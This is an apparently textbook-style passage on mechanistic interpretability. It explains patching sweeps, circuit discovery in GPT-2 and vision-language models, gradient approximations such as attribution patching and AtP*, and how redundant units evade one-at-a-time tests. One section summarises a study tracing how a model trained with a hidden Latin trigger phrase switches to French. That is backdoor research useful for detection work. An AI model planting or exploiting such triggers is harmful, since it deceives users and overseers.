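A single sweep gives each unit a score but doesn't show how the units work together. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used a series of sweeps to trace the computation backwards from the output. They studied indirect object identification, where the model has to complete a sentence with one name (such as "Mary") rather than the name that is repeated (such as "John"). GPT-2 small prefers the right name in 99.3% of the sentences, and that name's logit is 3.56 higher on average.

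They used path patching, which changes only what one head passes along a chosen route, and took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names. The search went as follows:

1. They patched the route from each head at the final position to the logits. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 turned out to raise the logit difference substantially, and two in layers 10 and 11 to lower it.
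2. They patched the route from each head to the queries of the three helpful heads, since a head's queries determine where it looks. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 stood out.
3. They patched the route from each head at the second "John" to the values of those four heads, which led to four earlier heads.
4. Two of the four appeared to depend on information from still earlier heads, so the researchers searched for heads that affect their keys and found two more.
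5. They removed the three helpful heads from step 1 and repeated the first sweep, which brought out eight backup heads that take over when the others are missing.

The final circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. In the order in which information passes through them, they are:

| Class | What the heads do |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before |
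| Duplicate token heads | Look back from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | Give much the same signal, using the record from the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Bring the signal to the final position and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Look at "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Look at "Mary" and lower its logit |
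| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The sweeps found the heads, but working out their roles required further tests. For example, Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover head would output if it attended only to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens whose logits the head raised most, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

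To test the whole circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with three unrelated names. This left the logit difference at 87% of its original value. How concentrated the behaviour is depends on the unit counted. The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144, but each belongs to the circuit only at particular positions, so the circuit includes just 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

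The circuit also depends on the MLPs, which the researchers left intact and didn't search in detail. Removing any one MLP after the first did little damage, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) shows the same route through the model with a simpler sweep. It restored the residual stream at each of 12 layers and 15 positions on 30 pairs of prompts, and the final position became the important one by layers 10 and 11.

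### Every head of a vision-language model

Recent sweeps cover larger models and more kinds of input. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that answers questions about images. Each image showed a row of panels, with a shape and a letter in each panel, and a typical question was "What is the letter inside the star?"

The researchers designed the prompts so that the model's answer would show what information a patch carried. Suppose the correct panel is the fifth in one run and the second in the other, and the researchers patch a head's output from the first run into the second. If the model then gives the letter in the fifth panel of the second run's image, the patch carried a location. If it gives the correct letter from the first run's image, the patch carried the answer itself.

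They patched each of the 1,152 heads in the language part of the model, at the word for the shape, on 200 pairs of runs, for a total of 230,400 patched runs. They ranked the heads by how much each patch raised the logit of the letter at the new location relative to that of the original answer. To decide how many heads to keep, they patched the best 1, 2, 4 and up to 128 heads together on another 100 pairs. They then tested the chosen group on 500 new pairs, which matters because picking the best of 1,152 heads on a small sample will include some that did well by luck.

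Patching the top 16 heads moved the answer to the new location in 85.9% of cases. Patching 16 random heads from the same layers did so in at most 0.1%. Further sweeps found 16 heads that carry the location to the position where the model answers, and 32 heads that use it to read the letter. But when several panels contained the right shape and the model had to list all the letters, Gandikota and colleagues found no small group of heads that determines which panel comes next. This was spread over layers 20 to 25.

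Their search left out the vision encoder, which turns the image into vectors for the language model. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) included it, patching every attention head in three vision-language models on questions about spatial relations such as left and right. Patching several heads in the middle and late layers of the language model restored the right answer, while patching any head in the vision encoder had an effect of about zero. The encoder may still be essential to the task, since all information about the image passes through it. If many of its heads carry the same information, replacing one will change very little. A single head also had less effect in models with more heads, so the size of a head's effect is hard to compare between models.

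### Partial sweeps of newer models

Many studies test every layer but only some of the smaller units. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined Gaperon-8B, a model trained to switch from English to French after a particular nine-token Latin phrase. They replaced the phrase with noise, restored one unit at a time at the last position, and measured the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens. They used 100 prompts, with five noise samples for each.

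Kulumba and colleagues tested the attention output and the MLP output of all 32 layers. They tested single heads only in layers 3 to 6, where the model puts the phrase together, which covers 128 of its 1,024 heads. The MLP in the last layer restored 62% of the effect and the attention in layer 17 restored 22%, with a wide margin of error. No single head they tested restored more than about 3%, and the best ten together restored only 20% to 25%. So the model detects the phrase with many heads and produces the French output mostly with one MLP. As with the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example, though, the MLP's saved output already includes the work of earlier layers.

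Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how models assemble words from pieces. Llama 2 7B normally reads "poor" as one token, but the researchers could also split it into "po" and "or". To measure how well the model assembled a split word, they compared its late-layer state at the second piece with its state for the whole word. The model does well with "poor" but badly with "error" split into "err" and "or". For 6,409 such pairs of words, they patched activations at the second piece from the successful word into the unsuccessful one and measured how much closer the state came to that of the successful word.

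They tested the attention output and the MLP output of every layer, then individual heads in layer 1 only (the second layer, counting from zero). The attention in layer 1 closed 53% of the gap. One head closed 17% alone and two others closed 7% together, but all three together closed 39%, more than the 24% expected from adding the two results.

The result also depended on which piece the words shared. With pairs such as "folder" and "food", which both start with "fo", patching the same attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the MLP in layer 1 closed 53%. Attention brings information about the earlier piece, so patching it has almost no effect when both words share that piece. With only one kind of pair, Busigin and Pinter would have found only half of the mechanism. They found that attention and the MLPs had the same roles in twelve models, though in some the process took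 up to ten layers.

Researchers have also run sweeps on models that control robots. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. They changed the instruction, for instance by swapping "left" and "right", and measured how far the predicted movement was from a recorded demonstration. They tested only the layers of the module that generates movements, first estimating the effects from gradients and then checking the most important layers by patching.

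In GR00T N1.7, the effects were mostly in certain early layers that bring in information from the rest of the model. In π0.5, they were in the earliest layers and some later ones. The two models do the same task, so the task alone doesn't determine where the effects are. The finding for π0.5 is less certain because its gradient estimates didn't agree with actual patching, while those for GR00T N1.7 did.

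### How concentrated are the effects?

The table lists the smallest groups these studies reported. The last column uses each study's own measure, so its figures can't be ranked against each other.

| Study | Group | Share of the units tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | 10 heads | 7% | Matched the effect of patching all heads |
| Vig and colleagues | About 400 neurons | 4% | Matched the effect of patching all neurons |
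| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 18% | Kept 87% of the logit difference |
| Gandikota and colleagues | 16 heads | 1.4% | Moved the answer in 85.9% of cases |
| Kulumba and colleagues | 10 heads | 8% | Restored 20–25% of the effect |
| Busigin and Pinter | 3 heads | 9% | Closed 39% of the gap |

The last two rows give shares of the heads in a few layers that the researchers had already selected. As shares of all the heads in the model, the figures are about 1% and 0.3%.

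Comparisons with random groups give some reason to trust the pattern. *Representations in Motion* (2026) patched every head, one at a time, and found that only a handful in the middle layers had a large effect. Patching the best heads together recovered most of the change in behaviour, while patching the same number of random heads recovered almost none.

But how concentrated the effects appear can depend on the intervention. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) tested a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data and has three heads in each layer. When the researchers ablated the heads, one head in the first layer had about five times the effect of any other head in any layer. When they patched clean activations into a damaged run, all three heads had similar peak effects, of 0.23, 0.20 and 0.23 on the study's scale.

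### Does concentration depend on the task?

Vig and colleagues had already found effects spread much more evenly over the layers of GPT-2 medium when they replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they". They suggest that the model had not learned a distinct representation of gender-neutral reference. In the recent studies, a small group of heads matches a shape to a panel, while choosing the next panel involves many parts of the model.

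Most sweeps can't show how often a behaviour depends on only a few units, because researchers choose tasks that suit the method. The method needs a metric and matched prompts, so researchers tend to choose tasks with a short answer and a clear rule, such as picking one of two names. Mechanisms concentrated in a few units may be more common in these tasks than in writing an essay or planning a program.

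Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, started from ordinary text instead. They used gradients to estimate how much each MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B affected the next token on ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. They then looked for groups of up to 128 neurons that were often important on the same prompts. They intervened on neurons only after finding these groups, to test them on another ten million prompts.

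A group had to pass two main tests within one or more of its layers. Removing the group had to change the output substantially (a KL divergence of at least 0.7), and keeping it while removing almost all the other MLP neurons in those layers had to change the output little (at most 0.2). Removing almost all the MLP neurons in the layers also had to change the output, because otherwise the second test would be too easy to pass.

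One group of six neurons, out of 86,016 in the same six layers, is enough to make the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing them gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping them and four neurons that are important on a large share of all prompts, and removing the rest, gave 0.053.

Only 10.3% of the prompts had a group that passed the tests in at least one layer, compared with 3% for random groups, and only 3.3% had a group that passed across twelve or more layers at once. Shilov and colleagues used a language model to sort the groups by function. Of the prompts that the sorted groups explained, the largest shares involved common phrases (31.3%), suppressing particular tokens (19.6%), formatting (19.4%) and grammar (15.3%). Retrieval and computation made up only 2.9%.

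This fits the idea that small groups of neurons mostly handle frequent and narrow patterns. But the percentages also depend on how often each kind of behaviour occurs in the text. Retrieval could have a low share just because few prompts require it, and this method finds frequent patterns more easily. Comparing the kinds of task directly would require knowing what fraction of all retrieval prompts, and of all grammar prompts, have a small group that passes.

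The true figure could be higher than 10.3%, because the method considers only the last position in each prompt and misses groups that rarely appear in the data. The 10.3% may also look too favourable, since a prompt counts as explained if a group accounts for the MLP's contribution in just one of the model's 32 layers.

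## How can the search be run when there are billions of units?

A sweep needs one run of the model for each unit on each pair of prompts. That is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but the number of runs grows quickly with smaller units, longer prompts and larger models. Kramár and colleagues give the example of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens it has 2.7 billion neuron units, because each of its roughly 2.6 million MLP neurons counts once per token. If each run took a tenth of a second, patching every unit on one pair of prompts would take more than eight years.

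Searches on this scale estimate most effects rather than measuring them. Shilov and colleagues, for example, used gradients to avoid 4.6 trillion runs, one for each of 458,752 neurons on each of ten million prompts.

### Estimating every effect at once

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a way to score all the units after only three passes through the model. It relies on the gradient of the metric with respect to an activation, which is the rate at which the metric changes as the activation changes slightly. If L(a) is the metric when a unit has activation a, and a′ is the activation on the counterfactual prompt, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

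L(a′) ≈ L(a) + (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

Subtracting L(a) from both sides leaves an estimate of the unit's effect:

I(n) ≈ (counterfactual activation − clean activation) · gradient

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the counterfactual prompt, and the gradient on the clean run is 0.3. The estimated effect is (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.3 = −0.45. For a unit with many activation values, such as a head's output, the researcher multiplies each difference by its own gradient and adds the results.

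The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and save every activation.
3. Run one backward pass from the metric on the clean prompt. This uses backpropagation, the algorithm that trains neural networks, which works back from the output layer by layer and calculates the gradient for every activation along the way.
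4. For each unit, subtract the two activations and multiply by the gradient.

Only the last step grows with the number of units, and it takes a few arithmetic operations per unit. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which is about as much computation as four forward passes, so Nanda estimates that it needs about 30,000 times less computation. Nanda admits that the comparison is a little unfair, because a researcher could first patch each head at all positions together and then patch individual positions only for the heads that matter.

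The estimate is exact if the metric changes linearly as the activation moves from one value to the other, so it works best for small changes. On indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that it agreed well with real patching for the outputs of heads and of most layers, but poorly for the residual stream and the first MLP. The residual stream passes through layer normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size, so the size of a change matters relative to the whole vector. Replacing the whole vector is therefore a large change. The first MLP in GPT-2 small acts as an extension of the token embeddings. Nanda thinks a linear estimate is unlikely to work well there because there are only about 50,000 possible tokens, with nothing in between.

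### Two ways to miss an important unit

Overestimates do little harm, because the researcher can patch the units with the highest estimates and discard those that turn out not to matter. But the researcher never patches units with low estimates, so the search can miss an important unit if its estimate is too low. Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons for such underestimates.

One is saturation in the attention heads. A head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position it can see, and converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. This conversion is called the softmax. If only one score changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid:

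weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where s is the score relative to the others. Suppose a patch moves s from 6 to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of about 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a change of only −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02. In the opposite direction the estimate would be quite good. The slope at −2 is 0.105, which predicts a change of +0.84 when the true change is +0.88. So the same unit can be found or missed depending on which prompt the researcher treats as the clean one.

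The other reason is that a unit's direct effect on the output can nearly cancel its indirect effect through later units. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, so the total is 0.05. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect effect by 5%, giving −0.9975, the estimated total is 0.0025, which is 20 times too small.

### The repairs in AtP*

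Kramár and colleagues made two changes to attribution patching and called the result AtP*. For queries and keys, they calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what happens afterwards:

I(n) ≈ (patched weights − clean weights) · gradient with respect to the weights

In the example above, the first factor is now −0.88 rather than −0.02. The calculation is harder for keys than for queries, because one key affects the weights at every later position. A naive calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. But changing one key rescales all the other weights by the same factor, and using this fact reduces the time to the square of the length. Recomputing the weights for all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

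The second change, GradDrop, deals with cancellation. Kramár and colleagues take each layer in turn and zero the gradient that flows back through its output, which removes every indirect route through that layer. A model with L layers therefore gives L estimates for each unit. They add up the absolute values of these estimates and divide by L − 1, since the estimate that removes the unit's own layer is always zero.

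If the unit with effects of +1.00 and −0.9975 is in a 12-layer model, and its whole indirect effect passes through one later layer, removing that layer gives an estimate of 1.00. Removing the unit's own layer gives 0, and removing any of the other ten gives 0.0025. The combined score is (1.00 + 10 × 0.0025) / 11, or about 0.093. This is higher than the true effect of 0.05, but less harmful than an estimate of 0.0025 because the unit is now more likely to be near the top of the list and get a real test. GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for each layer, although reusing intermediate results roughly halves the extra computation.

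Kramár and colleagues looked at the three worst misses that GradDrop corrected among one model's neurons. Two of these neurons had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. This fits the explanation that direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third neuron had no direct effect, so if cancellation hid it, the cancellation must have been between different indirect routes.

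### Patching many units in one run

Patching several units at once can also reduce the number of runs, without using gradients. In subset sampling, the researcher patches a random selection of units in each run, including each unit with a small probability p. The estimate for a unit is the average effect of the selections that include it minus the average effect of those that don't. For example, if selections that include a neuron have an average effect of 0.50 and the others 0.42, its estimated effect is 0.08. Every run contributes to the estimate for every unit. Each run can also use a different pair of prompts, so averaging over many pairs takes little extra computation.

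This works if the units' effects add up. Kramár and colleagues prove that if pairs of units also interact, the average error is p times the sum of the unit's interactions with all the others. If those interactions sum to 2.0 and p is 0.01, the estimate is off by 0.02 on average. They set p to 0.01 and 0.03 because larger values did consistently worse.

Block patching divides the units into fixed blocks and patches each block once. The researcher then tests the units one by one, starting with the block that had the largest effect. With 10,000 units in blocks of 100, the first round takes 100 runs and testing all the units in the best block takes another 100. Larger blocks mean fewer runs in the first round but more in the second. A hierarchical version repeatedly splits the most promising blocks into three, which avoids having to choose a single block size. Both versions can overlook a block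 in which one unit's positive effect cancels another's negative effect.

### Checking the candidates and bounding what was missed

Whichever estimate they use, Kramár and colleagues then actually patch the units, starting with the highest estimate and working down the list, a step they call verification. This removes false positives, but finding every false negative would require patching every unit on the list, which the estimates were meant to avoid.

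They therefore use subset sampling to put an upper limit on the effects of the units that were not near the top. The researcher sets aside the K units with the highest estimates and patches random selections of the rest. For each remaining unit, a statistical test (Welch's t-test) asks whether the results are compatible with an effect of size θ or more:

t = (θ − |average with the unit − average without it|) / standard error

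Suppose the neuron with averages of 0.50 and 0.42, a difference of 0.08, has a standard error of 0.02. With θ = 0.14, t is (0.14 − 0.08) / 0.02 = 3. If the neuron was in about 30 selections and its true effect were 0.14, a t this high would occur less than 1% of the time. The researcher can therefore rule out an effect that large with 99% confidence.

The limit for the whole list is the smallest θ that the test can rule out for every remaining unit. The conclusion then has the form "with 99% confidence, no unit outside the top 1,024 has an effect larger than θ". More runs usually lower θ. The test assumes that effects roughly add up and that the results are close to normally distributed. Kramár and colleagues checked these assumptions and found that they mostly held.

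### The tests on Pythia

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on four models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models built for research. For many values of K, they counted the forward passes needed to estimate the effects and then verify the K most important units. A perfect estimate would need only K passes.

One test on neurons used a prompt that called for the country after "City: Barcelona", with Beijing replacing Barcelona in the counterfactual prompt. Another used 100 pairs of prompts that call for "a" or "an". The tests on attention heads used a single indirect object identification (IOI) pair and a set of 120 pairs. A further test paired two unrelated passages of ordinary text, to check whether gradients work well only when the prompts differ in one small detail.

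Attribution patching beat subset sampling, block patching and the hierarchical version, and AtP* improved on it. Most of the improvement for attention came from recomputing the softmax. Finding 90% of the most important units took far fewer passes than finding all of them, so only a small minority of units had badly wrong estimates. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on the unrelated passages.

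GradDrop helped less on the sets of prompts, because a unit's effects that cancel on one pair of prompts often don't cancel on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP* for a single pair. For many pairs, they recommend attribution patching with the softmax repair for attention, and plain attribution patching for neurons.

The tests compared only the ranking of the units, so they don't show how accurate the estimated sizes are. They also used noising, except for a brief check of denoising, in which AtP* was notably worse at predicting effects on IOI. Kramár and colleagues could not explain this.

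### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients reduce the error from curvature by measuring the gradient at several points between the clean and counterfactual activations. The estimate is the change in the activation multiplied by the average gradient:

I(n) ≈ (a′ − a) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂a at a + (i/m)(a′ − a), for i = 1, …, m

In the saturation example, the true change in the attention weight is −0.88. A single gradient gave an estimate of −0.02, while ten steps from 6 to −2 give −0.91. The estimate approaches the true change as the number of steps increases.

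Moving each unit along its own path is slow because each one needs its own backward passes. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) estimates that doing this for the heads of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor. The model has 1,024 heads, so ten steps along each path take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, while patching every head directly would take 1,024 forward passes. Researchers can share the passes by moving many units along the path together, but each estimate then also reflects the changes in the other units.

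### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the single backward pass but replace the gradient with a different coefficient. The method, relevance patching, takes its rules from an older technique for explaining image classifiers. As the backward pass goes through the model, it treats some quantities as constants:

- In layer normalisation, it holds fixed the number by which the vector is divided.
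- In an activation function such as GELU, which multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1, it holds that factor fixed.
- Where the model multiplies two signals together, it gives each of them half the credit.

GELU shows why this can help. At x = −0.75, its value is −0.17 and its slope is almost zero. If a patch changes x to 0, the output rises by 0.17. The gradient predicts almost no change, while the fixed factor (0.227 here) predicts 0.75 × 0.227 = 0.17. This prediction is exact only because the new value is 0. If the patch changed x to 2, the output would rise by 2.12 and relevance patching would predict 0.62, which is still closer than the gradient's prediction.

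Holding the divisor in layer normalisation fixed sometimes increases the error. Kramár and colleagues analysed a toy model that only normalises a vector. The fixed divisor gave a smaller error for most patches that turned the vector by more than 60 degrees, but often gave a larger error for smaller turns. This suggests that fixing the divisor works better for patches to the whole residual stream than for patches to single neurons.

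Relevance patching has worked well for neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used it to rank the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". When they kept about 200 top neurons and replaced the other MLP neurons with their averages, the model's preference for the right verb was almost unchanged. Removing those 200 almost destroyed that preference. With integrated gradients, they needed more neurons for the same result and ten backward passes instead of one.

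Arora and colleagues also held the attention weights fixed, so their method did not count a neuron's effect on where later heads attend. A search that does this could miss neurons that matter mainly through that effect.

### How closely do the estimates track real patching?

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both kinds of estimate with real patching on 100 IOI prompts, for eight models. The table gives the correlation for four of the models, with attribution patching first and relevance patching second. A correlation of 1 would mean the estimates are exactly proportional to the true effects, apart from a constant shift.

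| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

Relevance patching did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models. For the MLPs of GPT-2 large, attribution patching was no better than guessing. But these units are the outputs of whole layers, where a straight-line estimate should be least accurate. Relevance patching had its lowest correlations on the largest model, Qwen2-7B, but one model isn't enough to tell whether size is the reason.

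Zhang and Wang tested smaller units, mainly attention heads, on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five heads with the largest true effects, they measured the average error as a share of the range of true effects. They also tried adding the next term of the Taylor series, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H contains the second derivatives of the metric. The last column shows the results of applying this correction in five small steps.

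| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients | Second-order correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | not run | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | not run | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | not run | 56.9% |

The error depends much more on the task than on the size of the model. Even the better methods were far off on factual recall. The counterfactual prompts for that task replaced a word with a random token, which may have caused unusually large changes in the activations. This can't be the whole explanation, because the prompts about years also had random tokens, and attribution patching's errors on those were 7% to 44%.

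An error of 18% can make the search miss a unit. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2, part of the known IOI circuit, has the seventh-largest true effect. Attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and so ranked the head 27th. A researcher who verified only the top 20 heads would have missed it. The second-order correction raised it to 12th.

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the network downstream of the patched unit. The curvature of the whole path from unit to output was 2 to 66 times that of the unit's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A repair that corrects only for the next function, as the softmax repair does for queries and keys, therefore leaves an important source of error uncorrected. But the second-order correction takes, by their count, one forward and two backward passes for a head, while patching that head gives the exact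 answer in one forward pass.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use real patches to improve the estimates. On a single prompt, the estimation errors for many neurons have the same sign, so Zhang et al. patch a small random sample of neurons in a layer, take the median error, and add it to the estimate for every neuron they haven't patched. They use their remaining patches to check the neurons with the largest estimates.

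In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 MLP neurons per layer, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time on verification alone. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons with about 256 real patches per layer. This is good evidence that gradients can find the strongest neurons in a model of this size, at least on simple tasks.

Estimating all the effects accurately is harder. Zhang and colleagues counted how many neurons per layer they had to verify, starting from the largest estimates, to bring the total error below 1% of the total effect. It took 32 neurons for subject-verb agreement, 2,416 for IOI, and 5,664 (40% of the layer) for factual completion.

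They also tried to learn each head's typical error from earlier prompts and use it to correct the estimated average effect over new ones. This reduced the error by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but raised it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, probably because they had measured heads only on prompts where the estimates were large, so the errors they learned from were not typical.

Gradient estimates that are accurate for one model may not be accurate for another. In the two robot-control models that Wulff and Cangelosi studied, the correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5. A researcher therefore needs to check the estimates against some real patches on each new model before relying on them.

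### Is an estimated search still exhaustive?

Attribution patching scores every unit without intervening on any of them, so by itself it only predicts what a sweep would find. Subset sampling and block patching do intervene on the units they cover, but mostly in groups, so the score for a single unit depends on an assumption about how the units' effects combine.

The researcher has verified each reported unit by patching it, so these units are as trustworthy as those from a full sweep. The search is less comprehensive, though, because nobody has tested the units further down the list. An estimated search can fairly be called exhaustive for effects above a stated size if the researcher also calculates a statistical limit on the effects of the untested units. Without that limit, only the list of units is exhaustive, and the search may have missed an important unit with a low estimate.

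## What does changing one unit at a time miss?

Real patching avoids the errors of gradient estimates, but a sweep can miss units that cause a behaviour even when every measurement is accurate. Each intervention changes one unit and lets the rest of the network run as usual. If two units do the same job, changing either one leaves the output the same, so both score zero.

### Two units and a truth table

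Suppose two attention heads, A and B, feed a later unit whose output determines the metric. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe three ways the later unit can combine them. An AND gate is active only if both heads are present, an OR gate is active if at least one is, and an ADDER gate adds the two contributions. Chen and colleagues built each gate in a one-layer toy transformer, and the table shows each gate's output in every state.

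| Head A | Head B | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Removed | Present | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Present | Removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Removed | Removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts in the top row and removes one head. Removing either head drops the AND gate's output from 1 to 0, so the sweep finds both heads. The OR gate's output stays at 1 whichever head is removed, so the sweep finds neither, although removing both would bring the output to 0.

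Denoising starts from the bottom row and restores one head at a time. Restoring either head raises the OR gate's output from 0 to 1, so the sweep finds both heads. The AND gate's output stays at 0, so the sweep finds neither. The ADDER gate's output changes whether a head is corrupted or restored.

Running both sweeps can still miss inputs that matter. If a unit has three inputs and is active when at least two are present, noising one input leaves two, so the unit stays active. Denoising one input supplies only one, so the unit stays inactive. Both sweeps give all three inputs a score of zero, and the researcher has to change two at once to find them.

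### What combining the two directions gains

Chen and colleagues used these gates to analyse three kinds of search, all of which look for connections between units:

- Greedy search removes connections one after another, and leaves out each one whose removal hardly changes the output.
- Learned masks choose all the connections together, by optimising how well a small set of them reproduces the output.
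- Gradient estimates score each connection with all the others intact.

With noising, all three methods recover AND and ADDER gates in full, but gradient estimates find neither input of an OR gate. An exact sweep misses both inputs too, because it also tests each unit with all the others intact.

Greedy search finds one of the two inputs. Removing A doesn't change the output, so the search leaves A out. Removing B then drops the output to 0, so the search keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A instead. Learned masks also keep only one input, because adding the second would make the circuit larger without changing the output. With denoising, the results for AND and OR gates are reversed, so all three kinds of search recover both inputs of an OR gate but at most one input of an AND gate.

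A researcher who runs both searches can also sort the connections by gate type. A connection that only the noising search finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only the denoising search finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate. This works only if the two searches return about the same number of connections. Otherwise the longer list contains ADDER connections that the shorter list leaves out, and the researcher will mistake them for AND or OR connections.

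Chen and colleagues tested combining the two directions in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, the task with the years and a grammar task. They removed each circuit from the model and measured how much of the behaviour was left. Less was left after removing circuits found with both directions than after removing circuits of the same size found with noising alone, and the difference was largest for gradient estimates. Using both directions also made the results more repeatable. In searches for 5,000 connections on IOI using learned masks, two runs with different random seeds disagreed on an average of about 510 more connections with noising alone than with both directions.

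The combined circuits mostly reproduced the model's output no better than the noising circuits did, so Chen and colleagues concede that a practical advantage is hard to demonstrate. The truth table predicts this result, since one input is enough to keep an OR gate active. The removal test can also fail to detect a missing input, because removing one input of an AND gate is enough to break it. A circuit that contains only one of the gate's inputs therefore scores as well as one that contains both.

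How much a one-directional sweep misses depends on how common each type of gate is, which is hard to tell because the proportions vary with the search method. Greedy search returned roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while the other two methods returned far fewer OR connections. Under all three methods, ADDER gates had the largest effect on the output, and a sweep in either direction can find their inputs. In the IOI circuit, OR gates nearly always joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head, while AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions.

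### Redundant neurons in Llama-3.1-8B

Shilov and colleagues measured redundancy directly in the group of six neurons that makes Llama-3.1-8B choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". They tested all 64 combinations of the six on 100 prompts. Throughout, they kept the other MLP neurons in the same six layers at zero, except a few active on many kinds of prompt, so no other neuron in those layers could take over. The table shows how far the output was from the original.

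| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

A sweep that removed these neurons one at a time would miss all six, since no single removal raises the divergence by more than about 0.01. Yet keeping only the neuron in layer 14 closes 86% of the gap between keeping none and keeping all six. Starting with all six removed and restoring one at a time would have found it.

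Shilov and colleagues call this pattern "redundant voting". It only roughly resembles an OR gate, because the neurons contribute unequally and only some small combinations work well.

Another group in the same model has seven neurons and copies names and terms from earlier in the prompt. Removing one of these neurons, in layer 23, raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so an ordinary sweep would find it easily. A neuron that scores low in a sweep may do nothing for the behaviour, or other neurons may do the same work.

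These figures come from prompts on which the whole group had already passed the tests for necessity and sufficiency, so they don't show how common such redundancy is. They also don't show whether the remaining neurons kept their usual activations. The neuron in layer 14 could have become more active when the one in layer 5 was missing, in which case some of the apparent redundancy would be a reaction to the intervention.

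### Checking a circuit for missing units

Redundancy also makes it hard to tell whether a proposed circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and combines their outputs with OR. Either circuit reproduces the behaviour by itself, so a researcher who has found only one sees no sign that the other is missing.

Their test removes the same set of heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit is complete, the two should still perform equally well. In the example, removing the one circuit the researcher knows about leaves no heads in the researcher's account to do the task, while the model still does it with the other circuit. The test should cover every set, but a circuit of 26 heads has 2^26 sets, or about 67 million, even if each head counts only once.

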